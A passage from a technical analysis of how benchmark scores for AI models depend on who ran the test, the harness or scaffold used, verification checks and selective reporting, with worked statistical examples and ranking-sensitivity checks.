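| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% | +7.1 |
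| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% | +9.6 |

Meta had adapted the original code for its paper. When Hugging Face ran that code, it got almost exactly the published score for LLaMA 65B. Nearly all of the 15-point gap between Meta's score and the leaderboard's therefore came from the harness rather than who ran the test. An analyst who had labeled the scores only "developer" and "independent" would have attributed the whole gap to Meta.

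The table also shows why a single correction for the harness can fail. The differences average −2.1 points, but their standard deviation is 9.5. Adding 2.1 points to every lm-eval-harness score would leave LLaMA 65B's score 12.7 points below its original score and RedPajama's 9.2 points above its original score. Falcon 40B would still rank first, ahead of two LLaMA models that beat it on the other implementations.

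A separate slope for each harness would help. Ten points on the original code correspond to about 4.4 on lm-eval-harness, and a line with that slope fits most models fairly well. Falcon 40B still lies 6.6 points above the line, so something about that model suited the harness.

EleutherAI later rewrote its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard. "lm-eval-harness" therefore refers to two different MMLU tests, so a harness term needs a separate category for each version.

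### Scaffolds, interfaces and hosting companies

Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important part of the setup for agent benchmarks, especially for weaker models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* republishes results from February 2026 for models under three scaffolds. The shared date suggests that one group ran all the tests.

| Model | SWE-Agent | MiniSWE-Agent | OpenHands | Loss from SWE-Agent to MiniSWE-Agent |
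|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% | 7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.2% | 70.8% | – | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6% | 71.1% | 71.3% | −0.5 |

Switching from SWE-Agent to MiniSWE-Agent lowers scores by an average of 3.0 points, but Sonnet's score falls 7.2 points relative to Opus's. If the four Claude scores had independent errors on 500 tasks, that 7.2-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.9. The actual standard error should be smaller because every run used the same tasks. This is fair evidence that the scaffold matters more for Sonnet, though repeated runs would settle the question.

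*Same Model, Different Harness*, a controlled experiment from August 2026, found a larger effect. According to Future AGI, it used the same model and 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks throughout and limited how much text the model could hold at once. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. The tight limit probably made the gain unusually large, because such a harness helps most when space runs out.

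A model's programming interface and the company hosting it can affect scores independently of the harness and the tester. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Faults at companies that host open models also affect scores, and Epoch AI found more of them with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 output tokens for GPQA Diamond, but several hosts set lower limits. Hosts often fix such faults, so they mostly affect scores from the first weeks after a release. An analyst should record the host separately and, with enough data, give it its own term.

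Infrastructure problems can also reduce the number of tasks tested, as they did in OpenAI's runs of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

Published scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro range from 45.89% to 55.4%. Future AGI compares one score from Scale AI, the company that built the benchmark, with three from Augment Code, which makes a coding agent called Auggie. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* lists two more scores from February 2026, and a chart by Quesma (2026) includes a self-reported score. AI Stats lists another score, dated to the model's release.

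| Who ran the test | Scaffold | Score | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | SWE-Agent | 45.89% | Future AGI |
| Augment Code | Claude Code | 49.75% | Future AGI |
| Augment Code | Cursor | 50.21% | Future AGI |
| Augment Code | Auggie | 51.80% | Future AGI |
| Not named | Apparently SWE-Agent | 51.6% | Wizwand |
| Not named | MiniSWE-Agent | 50.2% | Wizwand |
| Not named | Not stated | 52%, mean of five runs | AI Stats |
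| Self-reported | Claude Code | 55.4% | Quesma |

Scale's own pages support the first row. Scale Labs describes running the benchmark with SWE-Agent, and Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* gives a total of 730 problems. Solving 335 of 730 problems gives 45.89% after rounding, but no number of solved tasks out of the 731 that Future AGI mentions rounds to that score.

Augment's three scores come from a post it published in February 2026. Two of them, 49.75% and 51.80%, do not match a whole number of tasks out of 730 or 731, so Augment may have averaged several runs or left out some tasks. Future AGI notes that the post does not give the number of attempts allowed per task. Future AGI's copies of the scores are secondhand until an analyst checks them against the post.

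Future AGI attributes the gap between Scale's score and Augment's to the harness, but the tester changed too. Augment's three runs are a cleaner comparison because one company ran them all, and they differ by only about two points. Pairs that share a scaffold name but not a tester differ by much more. The two SWE-Agent scores are 5.7 points apart, as are the two Claude Code scores, and each gap is nearly as large as the whole range from 45.89% to 51.80%.

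Those 5.7-point gaps may still come from the setup, because a scaffold's name leaves out many of the settings used. Scale Labs reported 23.3% for GPT-5 with SWE-Agent. A later page from the same tester, Scale AI, lists 36.3%, 13 points higher, for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with the same scaffold, no cost limit and up to 250 turns.

Scale's leaderboard has also changed scaffolds, so differences between the scores of old and new models partly reflect the scaffold used. Future AGI found that several newer rows have a mini-swe-agent label that the row for Opus 4.5 lacks, although Morph, a company that sells coding tools, wrote in November 2026 that Scale tests every model with identical scaffolding.

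### A harness term and an interaction

Two more terms in the offset equation can represent these effects:

score(m, b, s, h) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b) + γ_s + η_h + δ_mh)

Here η_h (eta) is the average effect of harness h compared with a reference harness. The interaction δ_mh (delta) is the additional amount by which harness h helps or hurts model m. Both are zero for the reference harness. The source offset γ_s now covers only what remains after accounting for the harness.

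The two Claude models on SWE-bench Verified show what goes wrong without δ. In logits, moving from SWE-Agent to MiniSWE-Agent costs Opus 0.02 and Sonnet 0.38, an average of 0.20. Adding 0.20 to both MiniSWE-Agent scores gives these results:

| | MiniSWE-Agent score | After adding 0.20 logits | Actual SWE-Agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
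| Lead of Opus | 9.4 | 8.5 | 2.2 |

The constant overcorrects Opus, undercorrects Sonnet and leaves most of the false lead in place. Because it corrects only the average difference between harnesses, comparing models that respond differently to the harness requires a model-by-harness interaction term.

Interactions are hard to estimate because each combination of model and harness adds an unknown. Partial pooling makes this manageable. If a model has scores from only one harness, its δ stays near zero and its corrected score becomes more uncertain.

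#### Evidence that effects mostly add up

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model without interactions to public results from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model predicts whether an agent will solve a coding task from the ability of its language model plus the ability of its scaffold, minus the difficulty of the task.

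In the most relevant test, Ge and colleagues predicted results for pairs of model and scaffold that were absent from the training data, although the model and the scaffold had each appeared there in other pairs. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

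| Prediction method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Separate ability for each pair, fitted to all data | 0.949 | 0.935 |

Adding the two abilities thus comes close to the best result this kind of model can achieve. Ge and colleagues also gave each language model its own sensitivity to scaffolds, which is a simple form of interaction. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.939 with or without it.

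This is good evidence that additive effects predict individual successes well, but AUC is an insensitive measure for provenance work. A method that ignores the agent already reaches 0.852, because success depends so heavily on task difficulty. An interaction that moved a model's average score by five points might hardly change the AUC.

The data were also sparse. In the fit to all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, which is not enough to separate a scaffold's own effect from an interaction. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may no longer hold as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds. Their equation has no term for the tester, so differences between testers can end up in the scaffold estimates.

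#### Evidence for interactions

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a Bayesian method that can include such interactions and applies it to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. The study ran four models up to ten times per task and varied reasoning effort for two of them, o1 and o3-mini. The statistical model estimated a separate effect of reasoning effort for each AI model at each level of difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at all three levels but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. A single constant for "high effort" would therefore be wrong for o1 on hard tasks.

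On most tasks in that data, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues accounted for this by giving each task its own success rate, since ten attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that this kind of statistical model gave estimates of the effect of reasoning that were four times more stable across different amounts of data than those from a cluster bootstrap.

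Seah and colleagues used HiBayES in their hacking exercise. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents found ways around a missing tool, such as running Python from the command line. The effect of temperature depended on the model. Model E got worse as temperature rose, while Model F barely changed (one summary in their report swaps the two names).

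Even that interaction may not reflect a difference between the models themselves. Model F ran with top_p and top_k settings that limited unlikely words, and Model E did not. Those limits reduce the effect of temperature, so if the dataset doesn't record them, their interaction with temperature could look like a property of the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software uses logs from the Inspect evaluation framework, which record individual answers. Pooled datasets usually contain only average scores, so an analyst who wants the same structure will often have to fit the equation above to averages.

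### The smallest crossed experiment

Suppose a developer tests only with its own harness, while an evaluator tests only with a standard one. Adding 0.1 to the developer's source offset and subtracting 0.1 from the effect of its harness leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data determine only the sum of the two effects. Adding more models does not separate the two effects if every developer-reported score comes from the same harness.

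One additional run can separate them. The evaluator tests the same configuration again, this time with the developer's harness. These figures are hypothetical:

| | Developer's harness | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's run | 80% | – |
| Evaluator's run | 78% (new) | 72% |

The total gap is eight points. The evaluator's row shows that the harness accounts for six of them, and the first column shows that the other two come from who ran the test. If the developer will not share its harness, it can fill the empty cell by running the standard one instead. Having all four cells would also show whether the two effects are additive or whether the developer gets more out of its own harness than an outsider can.

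Hugging Face's MMLU comparison followed this three-cell pattern. Meta's paper reported the developer's score on the original code, and Hugging Face ran both the original code and lm-eval-harness.

Detecting an interaction requires a second model. The smallest version has two developers, P and Q, and one evaluator:

| Model | P's harness | Q's harness |
|---|---|---|
| P's model | Evaluator and developer P | Evaluator |
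| Q's model | Evaluator | Evaluator and developer Q |

The evaluator's four runs and the two developers' published scores give six scores in total. These are just enough to estimate six unknowns: a baseline for each model, one harness effect, one interaction and two source offsets. No scores remain for estimating random error, so the evaluator should repeat each run. All runs need the same tasks, model versions, hosts, budgets and number of attempts.

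The number of tasks limits how small an interaction the experiment can detect. If two runs on 731 tasks disagree on 15% of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An interaction compares two such differences, so its standard error is about 2.0 points. Interactions smaller than four points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

Scale AI and the unnamed tester on Wizwand both ran Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro with SWE-Agent, while Augment's score and the self-reported score on Quesma's chart both come from Claude Code. No tester has scores with both scaffolds, so the data cannot show whether Claude Code is a better scaffold than SWE-Agent. If Augment also ran SWE-Agent with its usual settings, that one run would connect the two groups and make the comparison possible.

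### When to leave the harness out

Controlling for the harness is sometimes a mistake, because choosing the harness is one of the ways a developer can affect its score. In the hypothetical example above, a regression with a harness term gives a source offset of two points, although the published score is eight points above the standard run. Which figure to use depends on the question:

| Question | Relevant gap |
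|---|---|
| What would the developer's model score in the standard setup? | 8 points |
| Can an outsider reproduce the score with the developer's harness? | 2 points |
| How much does the developer's harness improve the score? | 6 points |

If a dataset uses a standard reference condition, the analyst should subtract the full eight points from the developer's score, either as one combined gap or as separate harness and source effects. Subtracting the combined gap and then the harness effect would count the harness effect twice. If the reference is best performance and the developer's harness is a legitimate setup with a stated budget, the six points are real capability that the standard run missed, so the correction should leave them in the developer's score and add them to the evaluator's.

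The harness needs its own term when something other than the developer's choice links it to the source. For example, developers might publish mostly coding results while evaluators publish mostly question-answering results, and coding scaffolds might raise scores no matter who runs the test. Without a harness term, the source offset would absorb the effect of the scaffolds, and an analyst who applied it to developers' question-answering scores would adjust those scores for scaffolds that weren't used to produce them.

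## Handling verification flags and selective reporting

A verification flag marks whether anyone has checked a score. In the examples below, "checked" means that an independent party has confirmed the score with a full rerun, the strongest of the checks described earlier.

### Four ways to use a flag

Suppose a model has scores on six benchmarks, and solving the capability equation for each one gives six estimates of its ECI. The two checked scores imply 148 and 150. The four unchecked scores imply 151, 152, 153 and 156. Estimates from single benchmarks scatter around a model's true ECI with a standard deviation of 3 points. The analyst has four main options:

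- **Drop the unchecked scores.** This assumes that the two checked benchmarks represent the model fairly on their own.
- **Subtract an offset from them.** This assumes that unchecked scores are too high by a similar amount on average, and that matched pairs elsewhere in the dataset show how much. Here the offset is 2 points, with a standard error of 0.5.
- **Give them a larger error variance.** This assumes that unchecked scores are right on average but less precise. Here they have an additional error of 4 points, so their total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and each counts for 9/25 of a checked score.
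- **Give them less weight.** The analyst picks a number, here one half, as a judgement about how far to trust them.

| Treatment | Estimated ECI | Standard error | Error left if unchecked scores are 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 151.7 | 1.2 | +1.3 |
| Drop | 149.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Offset | 150.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Larger variance | 150.7 | 1.6 | +0.8 |
| Half weight | 151.0 | 1.3 | +1.0 |
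| Offset and larger variance | 149.8 | 1.6 | 0 |

Giving unchecked scores a larger variance or a lower weight reduces the error only because the model also has checked scores. If it had just the four unchecked scores, they would all have equal weight, and the estimate would be 153 under either treatment. Dropping them would remove the model from the index. Only the offset would change the estimate, lowering it to 151.

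In a least-squares fit, halving a score's weight gives the same estimate as doubling its error variance. In practice, though, an analyst can estimate the variance from the data. In Epoch AI's current model, the standard deviation of a score is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the predicted score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. An analyst could multiply σ_b by a factor κ for unchecked scores and estimate κ along with the model's other parameters. A κ of 1 would mean that unchecked scores scatter no more than checked ones.

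However, κ measures only scatter. If every unchecked score were too high by the same amount, κ could stay close to 1. On a benchmark with no checked scores, the data also cannot separate κ from σ_b. The best default is therefore to give unchecked scores both an offset and a larger variance, if there are enough matched pairs to estimate the offset. Weights chosen by hand are more useful for checking sensitivity, for example by refitting the model with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

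Dropping scores can leave very little data. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, removed 38 of the 148 benchmarks in a collection of developer-reported scores because their test settings conflicted. This reduced the number of prediction targets in their strictest analysis from 50 to three. But it improved predictions in a looser analysis with 66 targets, where the correlation between predicted and actual model rankings rose from 0.794 to 0.815.

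Any of these treatments requires a flag on each score. In a forum comment, YafahEdelman criticised an analysis of AI progress that used Artificial Analysis' index, in which some scores, especially for older models, were estimates. The analyst had wanted to give those scores less weight, but the data feed did not clearly label them.

### Which scores people check

The offset in the example came from scores that someone had chosen to rerun, and that choice is rarely random:

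- **Fame and recency.** Epoch AI gives priority to leading releases from the main AI labs. Minor models and old ones have fewer independent results.
- **Access.** Epoch can test only models that it can run, so it has no results of its own for models that stayed inside a company, such as Google's PaLM and Gopher.
- **Suspicion.** A surprisingly high score is more likely to make someone run the test again.

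Checking suspicious scores more often than ordinary ones can badly distort an estimated offset. Suppose a dataset has 100 developer-reported scores, ten of which are surprisingly high given the models' other results. Evaluators rerun all ten and find an average gap of 8 points. They also rerun nine of the 90 ordinary scores and find an average gap of 1 point. The mean gap across the 19 matched pairs is (10 × 8 + 9 × 1)/19, or 4.7 points. If the nine are typical of the ordinary scores, the mean gap for all 100 is only 1.7 points.

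### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. To learn how often the test is right, they need a definitive examination such as a biopsy, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose screening result was positive. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for the resulting verification bias.

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, illustrates it with 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The screening test detects 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80%. Doctors examine everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative:

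| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Examined, disease found | 80 | 2 |
| Examined, no disease | 90 | 81 |
| Not examined | 0 | 747 |
| Total | 170 | 830 |

Among the examined patients, the test appears to detect 80 of 82 cases, or 98%. Begg and Greenes's method takes the disease rate among examined patients with each test result and applies it to all patients with that result. This gives 170 × 80/170 = 80 cases among the positives and 830 × 2/83 = 20 among the negatives, so the corrected sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20) = 80%.

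The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a heart test given to 487 emergency patients, only 78 of whom had the definitive examination. The estimated sensitivity falls from 74.1% to 24.0%.

For benchmark scores, the analyst groups developer-reported scores by whatever influenced the decision to check them, such as the developer, the release year and how surprising the score was. The analyst then averages the groups' mean gaps, weighting each by the total number of scores in the group, checked or not. In the example with 100 scores, this gives (10 × 8 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.7 points.

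The average of 1.7 points is still the wrong correction for the 81 unchecked scores, because they are all ordinary and need the ordinary group's offset of 1 point. Alonzo similarly observes that, in medicine, the share of positive results that are correct needs no adjustment when checking depends only on the test result, because that share already describes a single group. An analyst who includes the reasons for checking as terms in the offset model therefore gets a suitable offset for each group without separate reweighting.

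### When the correction fails

Begg and Greenes's method assumes that, within each group, the choice of which cases to check is effectively random. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that analysts cannot test this assumption with the data at hand. An evaluator may rerun a score because of a rumour or a private complaint, and nobody records such reasons.

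One response is to calculate the result under a range of assumptions about the unchecked cases. If the mean gap for the 81 unchecked scores could be anywhere from −1 to +3 points, the mean for all 100 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.3. Alonzo describes a medical version of this approach that finds every combination of error rates consistent with the data.

Corrected estimates are also unstable when few cases have been checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, consider a cancer screening study with 500 patients. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy. If two of those biopsies find cancer, the corrected sensitivity of the scan is 77%, and if only one does, it is 87%. One patient's result changes the estimate by ten percentage points because each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten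 people.

The nine ordinary scores in the benchmark example also represent ten scores each. If one of the nine gaps had been 10 points instead of 1, the corrected mean would have risen from 1.7 to 2.6.

The method works by scaling up checked scores, so it cannot be used for a group that has none. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls the medical equivalent "extreme verification bias" and concludes that the tests' error rates cannot be estimated in that case. For models that no outsider can run, any offset has to come from other groups, and the analyst should label it as an assumption.

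Finally, the checks may not be comparable. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a physical test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most of those who passed only had a follow-up phone call. Treating the checks as equivalent made passing the test look more reassuring than it was. When de Groot and colleagues corrected the figures to represent X-rays alone, the share of passing patients who had no fracture fell below the desired 97%.

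Reruns that use different harnesses also count as different kinds of check. If evaluators test famous models with a custom scaffold and minor ones with a plain scaffold, the gaps for the two groups measure different things. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each kind of check. For benchmarks, this means using a separate offset for each evaluator's setup.

### Scores that nobody published

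As noted earlier, a benchmark without a developer's score produces no matched pair, so an offset cannot capture what a developer left out.

Such omissions can raise a model's estimated capability substantially. Suppose the estimates of a model's ECI from ten benchmarks have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, as before, and the developer publishes only the five highest. The average of those five would be about 2.2 points too high. Subtracting a source offset would not help, because no individual score is wrong.

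#### An experiment with hidden scores

Lin and Lin tested how omissions affect rankings by hiding known scores. They used results for 30 model configurations on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, where 99.6% of the scores were available. They estimated each model's capability from the remaining scores, then compared the resulting ranking with the models' scores on 25 tasks not used in the fit. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

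Some runs kept scores at random, while others strongly favoured high or low scores. At the strongest setting, a score one standard deviation above the benchmark's average had about 55 times the selection weight of a score one standard deviation below it.

| Scores kept | Low scores favoured | Random | High scores favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0739 | 0.1735 | 0.1124 |
| 50% | 0.1343 | 0.2121 | 0.1331 |
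| 75% | 0.1881 | 0.2058 | 0.1480 |

Selection in either direction made the rankings worse than random omission did. Favouring low scores harmed the rankings more when only a quarter of the scores remained, but with three quarters remaining, favouring high scores reduced the correlation by 0.058, compared with 0.018 for favouring low ones. Each figure averages only three random draws, so small differences between cells mean little. The correlations are low throughout, which suggests that a single capability number predicts these tasks poorly even without selection.

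The experiment only approximates cherry-picking by developers. Lin and Lin compared each score with other models' scores on the same benchmark, so favouring high scores mostly kept the results of strong models and hid those of weak ones. A developer would instead hide its results on benchmarks where its own model did unusually badly. Rank correlation also does not measure how far a model's capability estimate has risen.

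In a separate test, Lin and Lin copied the pattern of gaps from real developers' reports onto the BIG-bench data without looking at the scores. The correlation fell from 0.230 to 0.084. Sparse, uneven reporting can therefore greatly weaken a correlation even when nobody is hiding bad results. Lin and Lin add that they don't know the unpublished results missing from their own collection of developer reports, so they cannot tell from this experiment how selective those reports were.

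#### Looking for omissions

An analyst cannot recover the missing scores but can often tell where a score would be expected. If a developer reported a benchmark for its previous model and rivals still report it, its absence from the new model card is worth recording in the dataset. The omission may have an innocent reason, such as saturation of the benchmark.

The analyst can then test how much the omissions could matter. If a model has n published scores and m missing ones, and the missing scores would have implied a capability d points lower on average, including them would lower the model's average by d × m/(n + m). With six published scores, four missing ones and a difference of 5 points, the average would fall by 2 points. If a ranking changes under plausible values of d, the published scores are not enough to establish it.

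Running the missing tests is better. An evaluator should choose the benchmarks before seeing any results and then publish every result, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Keeping the highest score

When a model has several scores on one benchmark, analysts can introduce their own selection by choosing which to keep. Ho and colleagues kept the highest score across evaluation settings, and Epoch AI's index still does, including when different companies hosted the model. The index combines results only for models that share a name and release date, so versions of GPT-4o released on different dates stay separate.

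Epoch aims to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities, and the rule suits that aim when settings really differ. For Kimi K3 on GPQA Diamond, it keeps the 93.1% from maximum effort and drops the 84.9% from low effort. It also discards results from a hosting company whose faults lowered the score.

The rule causes an upward bias when the settings are equally good, because it then selects the luckiest measurement. For two scores x and y, the higher one equals their average plus half the distance between them:

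max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

If both have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average distance between them is 2σ/√π, so the higher score is too high by σ/√π on average. With an error of 2.5 points, that is 2.5/1.77, or 1.4 points. The bias grows with the number of measurements:

| Equally good measurements | Average bias of the highest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points |
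| 3 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 2.6 points |
| 8 | 3.6 points |

Popular models gain most from this because more people test them. The bias also affects every benchmark on which a model has several scores, so averaging across benchmarks does not remove it.

These figures are upper estimates for runs on the same questions. If the questions happen to suit a model, all its scores rise together, and that part of the error does not affect which score is highest. If the two scores share 80% of their error variance, the bias falls from 1.4 points to 0.6. The bias also nearly disappears when one setting is clearly better. With independent errors of 2.5 points and a true difference of 5 points, the highest score exceeds the better setting's true score by only about 0.1 points on average.

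Applying the rule across sources would be much worse. Suppose developers' scores exceed independent ones by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points, as in Donahue's matched pairs. If the gaps are normally distributed, the higher score in each pair would average 7.3 points above the independent one, compared with 5 points if the analyst always used the developer's score. Epoch's stated rule covers settings and hosting companies, and its list places each benchmark in a single source category, so this problem may seldom arise in its index. Analysts who pool several collections should choose the source before applying the rule.

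A safer approach is to choose one setting in advance, such as maximum effort, and average any repeated runs. When several sources have scored the same model and benchmark, Lin and Lin keep all the scores and divide the benchmark's weight equally among them. When they added 824 scores from Artificial Analysis on 13 benchmarks that developers had also reported, this method kept those benchmarks' share of the total weight nearly constant, at 33.7% compared with 33.8% before. Counting every score fully would have raised it to 41.7%.

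### Benchmarks that labs do and do not report

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of benchmark gaming by comparing models' capabilities on two sets of benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight AI labs had publicly reported a score on it. They compared nine of these benchmarks with ten that the labs had not reported, using only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two sets similar in difficulty.

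They fitted capabilities separately on each set, using one shared benchmark as an anchor to put both fits on the same scale, and repeated this with different anchors. On average, estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that labs reported. To see whether chance could explain this, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. The p values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not statistically significant.

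Ho and colleagues call the difference small and equate it to a sixth of a year (two months) of progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units per year it is 2.6 months. It would be about three points on the current ECI scale. A difference of this size matters little for a trend over several years. It matters more for comparing the best models, because the top ten in the paper were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

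The test could also have missed a fairly large effect. If the random splits gave roughly normal results, an average p value of 0.22 implies a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. A difference would then have needed to reach about 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant.

The comparison can detect only gains that differ between models. A gain that all models shared equally, however large, would just lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty.

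The result is also weak evidence about selective reporting, because most of the scores probably did not come from developers. The paper's release dates and labels identify the nine reported benchmarks. Epoch ran three of them itself: FrontierMath, the mock AIME contest and SWE-bench Verified. Of the other six, only Cybench is among the 14 benchmarks for which Epoch's index now uses developer-reported scores. The result is therefore mainly evidence about whether labs tune their models for well-known tests.

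Epoch AI's *FAQ* responds to the concern that developers "release only their best scores" by pointing to Epoch's own runs and independent leaderboards, which report results regardless of outcome.

This argument applies well to recent models with many independent scores, but those scores reduce the bias without removing it. In the earlier example, the developer's five published scores were 2.2 points too high on average. Adding five independent scores from benchmarks chosen in advance would still leave the model's average 1.1 points too high. The argument is weaker for older models, whose scores come more from developers' reports, and for leaderboards that rely on developers to submit results, since a developer can choose not to submit.

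## Checking how corrections change rankings

An analyst can check how a provenance correction changes a ranking by fitting the capability equation with and without the source and harness terms. Both fits need the same models, benchmarks, scores and weights, or the comparison will mix several effects. For example, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent refit of the ECI, gets different values from Epoch's because it uses a different set of benchmarks, treats each level of reasoning effort as a separate test-taker and includes human baselines. An analyst cannot tell from the two sets of values alone how much each change contributed.

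The comparison should cover every model, including those with no developer-reported scores. Epoch AI fits all its data jointly, so a model's ECI can shift even when its own scores have not changed.

### Ranks, pairs and the top group

The analyst first records each model's rank in both fits and reports the average and largest changes in rank. Kendall's τ (tau) measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

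*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, reports how its model ranking changes when one of its question collections is left out. Without the PMR-Reddit collection, τ between the new ranking and the full one was 0.758. One model moved five places, but the top and bottom models kept theirs. The reported correlations imply 12 models, or 66 pairs, so eight pairs changed order.

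Changing one factor at a time helps explain such moves. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two leaderboards that share eight submissions. The leaderboards ordered nine of the 28 pairs differently, and one submission moved five places. The study then changed only the scoring rule, keeping the submissions' outputs fixed, which explained part of the disagreement but not all.

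A change in rank means little if the two models were nearly tied, so the analyst should also estimate the probability that one model is better than the other. This is easy with a Bayesian fit, where the probability is the share of draws in which the first model has the higher capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the index typically has 1,000 draws, enough to estimate such a probability to within a few percentage points.

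One table from Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 159.4, and GPT-5.2 an ECI of 152.0, with an interval from 148.8 to 157.2. If these are 90% intervals and the errors are independent and roughly normal, Gemini 3 Pro has about a 71% chance of being the more capable model. If a correction lowered its score by three points relative to GPT-5.2, the order would reverse, but that chance would fall only to 38%, so it would be uncertain which model is better both before and after the correction.

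Both capabilities have to come from the same draw, so that shared errors cancel. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the original probability would be 79% instead of 71%.

Finally, the analyst compares the top group in each ranking, such as all models with at least a 5% chance of ranking first. A correlation over the whole list can hide changes in this group. Lin and Lin's ranking of 603 model configurations had a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with the Artificial Analysis index, but three of their top 20 were outside the index's top 20, and Kimi K3 at maximum effort was ninth in one ranking and 17th in the other. Both rankings used Artificial Analysis' measurements, so these differences came from the method and the choice of benchmarks, not from who ran the tests.

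### Which models a source offset can move

An offset that applies equally to every model's scores cannot change their order, because the estimated difficulties absorb it.

The order can change when models have different mixes of sources. Suppose every model has one score on every benchmark, all benchmarks have the same slope α and the same weight, and developers' scores are too high by γ logits. Correcting them changes model A's lead over model B by:

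−(γ/α)(p_A − p_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of each model's scores that come from developers. With an offset γ of 0.20 logits and a slope α of 0.10, γ/α is 2 ECI points. If developers supplied 80% of A's scores and 20% of B's, the correction reduces A's lead by 1.2 points. The table shows how large a lead the same offset could erase.

| Difference in developer-reported share | Largest lead the correction could erase |
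|---|---|
| 0 percentage points | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 ECI points |
| 25 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 |

The models most likely to change rank are therefore those with close rivals whose scores come from a different mix of sources. A useful check is to list every pair of models whose scores differ by less than the value in the right-hand column.

The formula assumes that developers and independent evaluators have both scored models on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI places each ECI benchmark in a single source category, so only offsets that differ between developers could substantially reorder the models in that index.

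Closely ranked models can also swap ranks for reasons unrelated to provenance. For recent models with similar ranks on Artificial Analysis' tests, Lin and Lin used eight benchmarks to predict which of two models would score higher on a ninth. The predictions were right about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One analysis of repeated answers to mathematics contests compared pairs of models that had both scored at least 95% and differed by one correct answer out of 180. In a second set of answers to the same questions, the order held in 24 of 32 comparisons and reversed in eight. To judge whether a correction matters, an analyst can refit the uncorrected statistical model to resampled data and see how many places the AI models move in the ranking by chance.

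### Adding independent scores to WildScores

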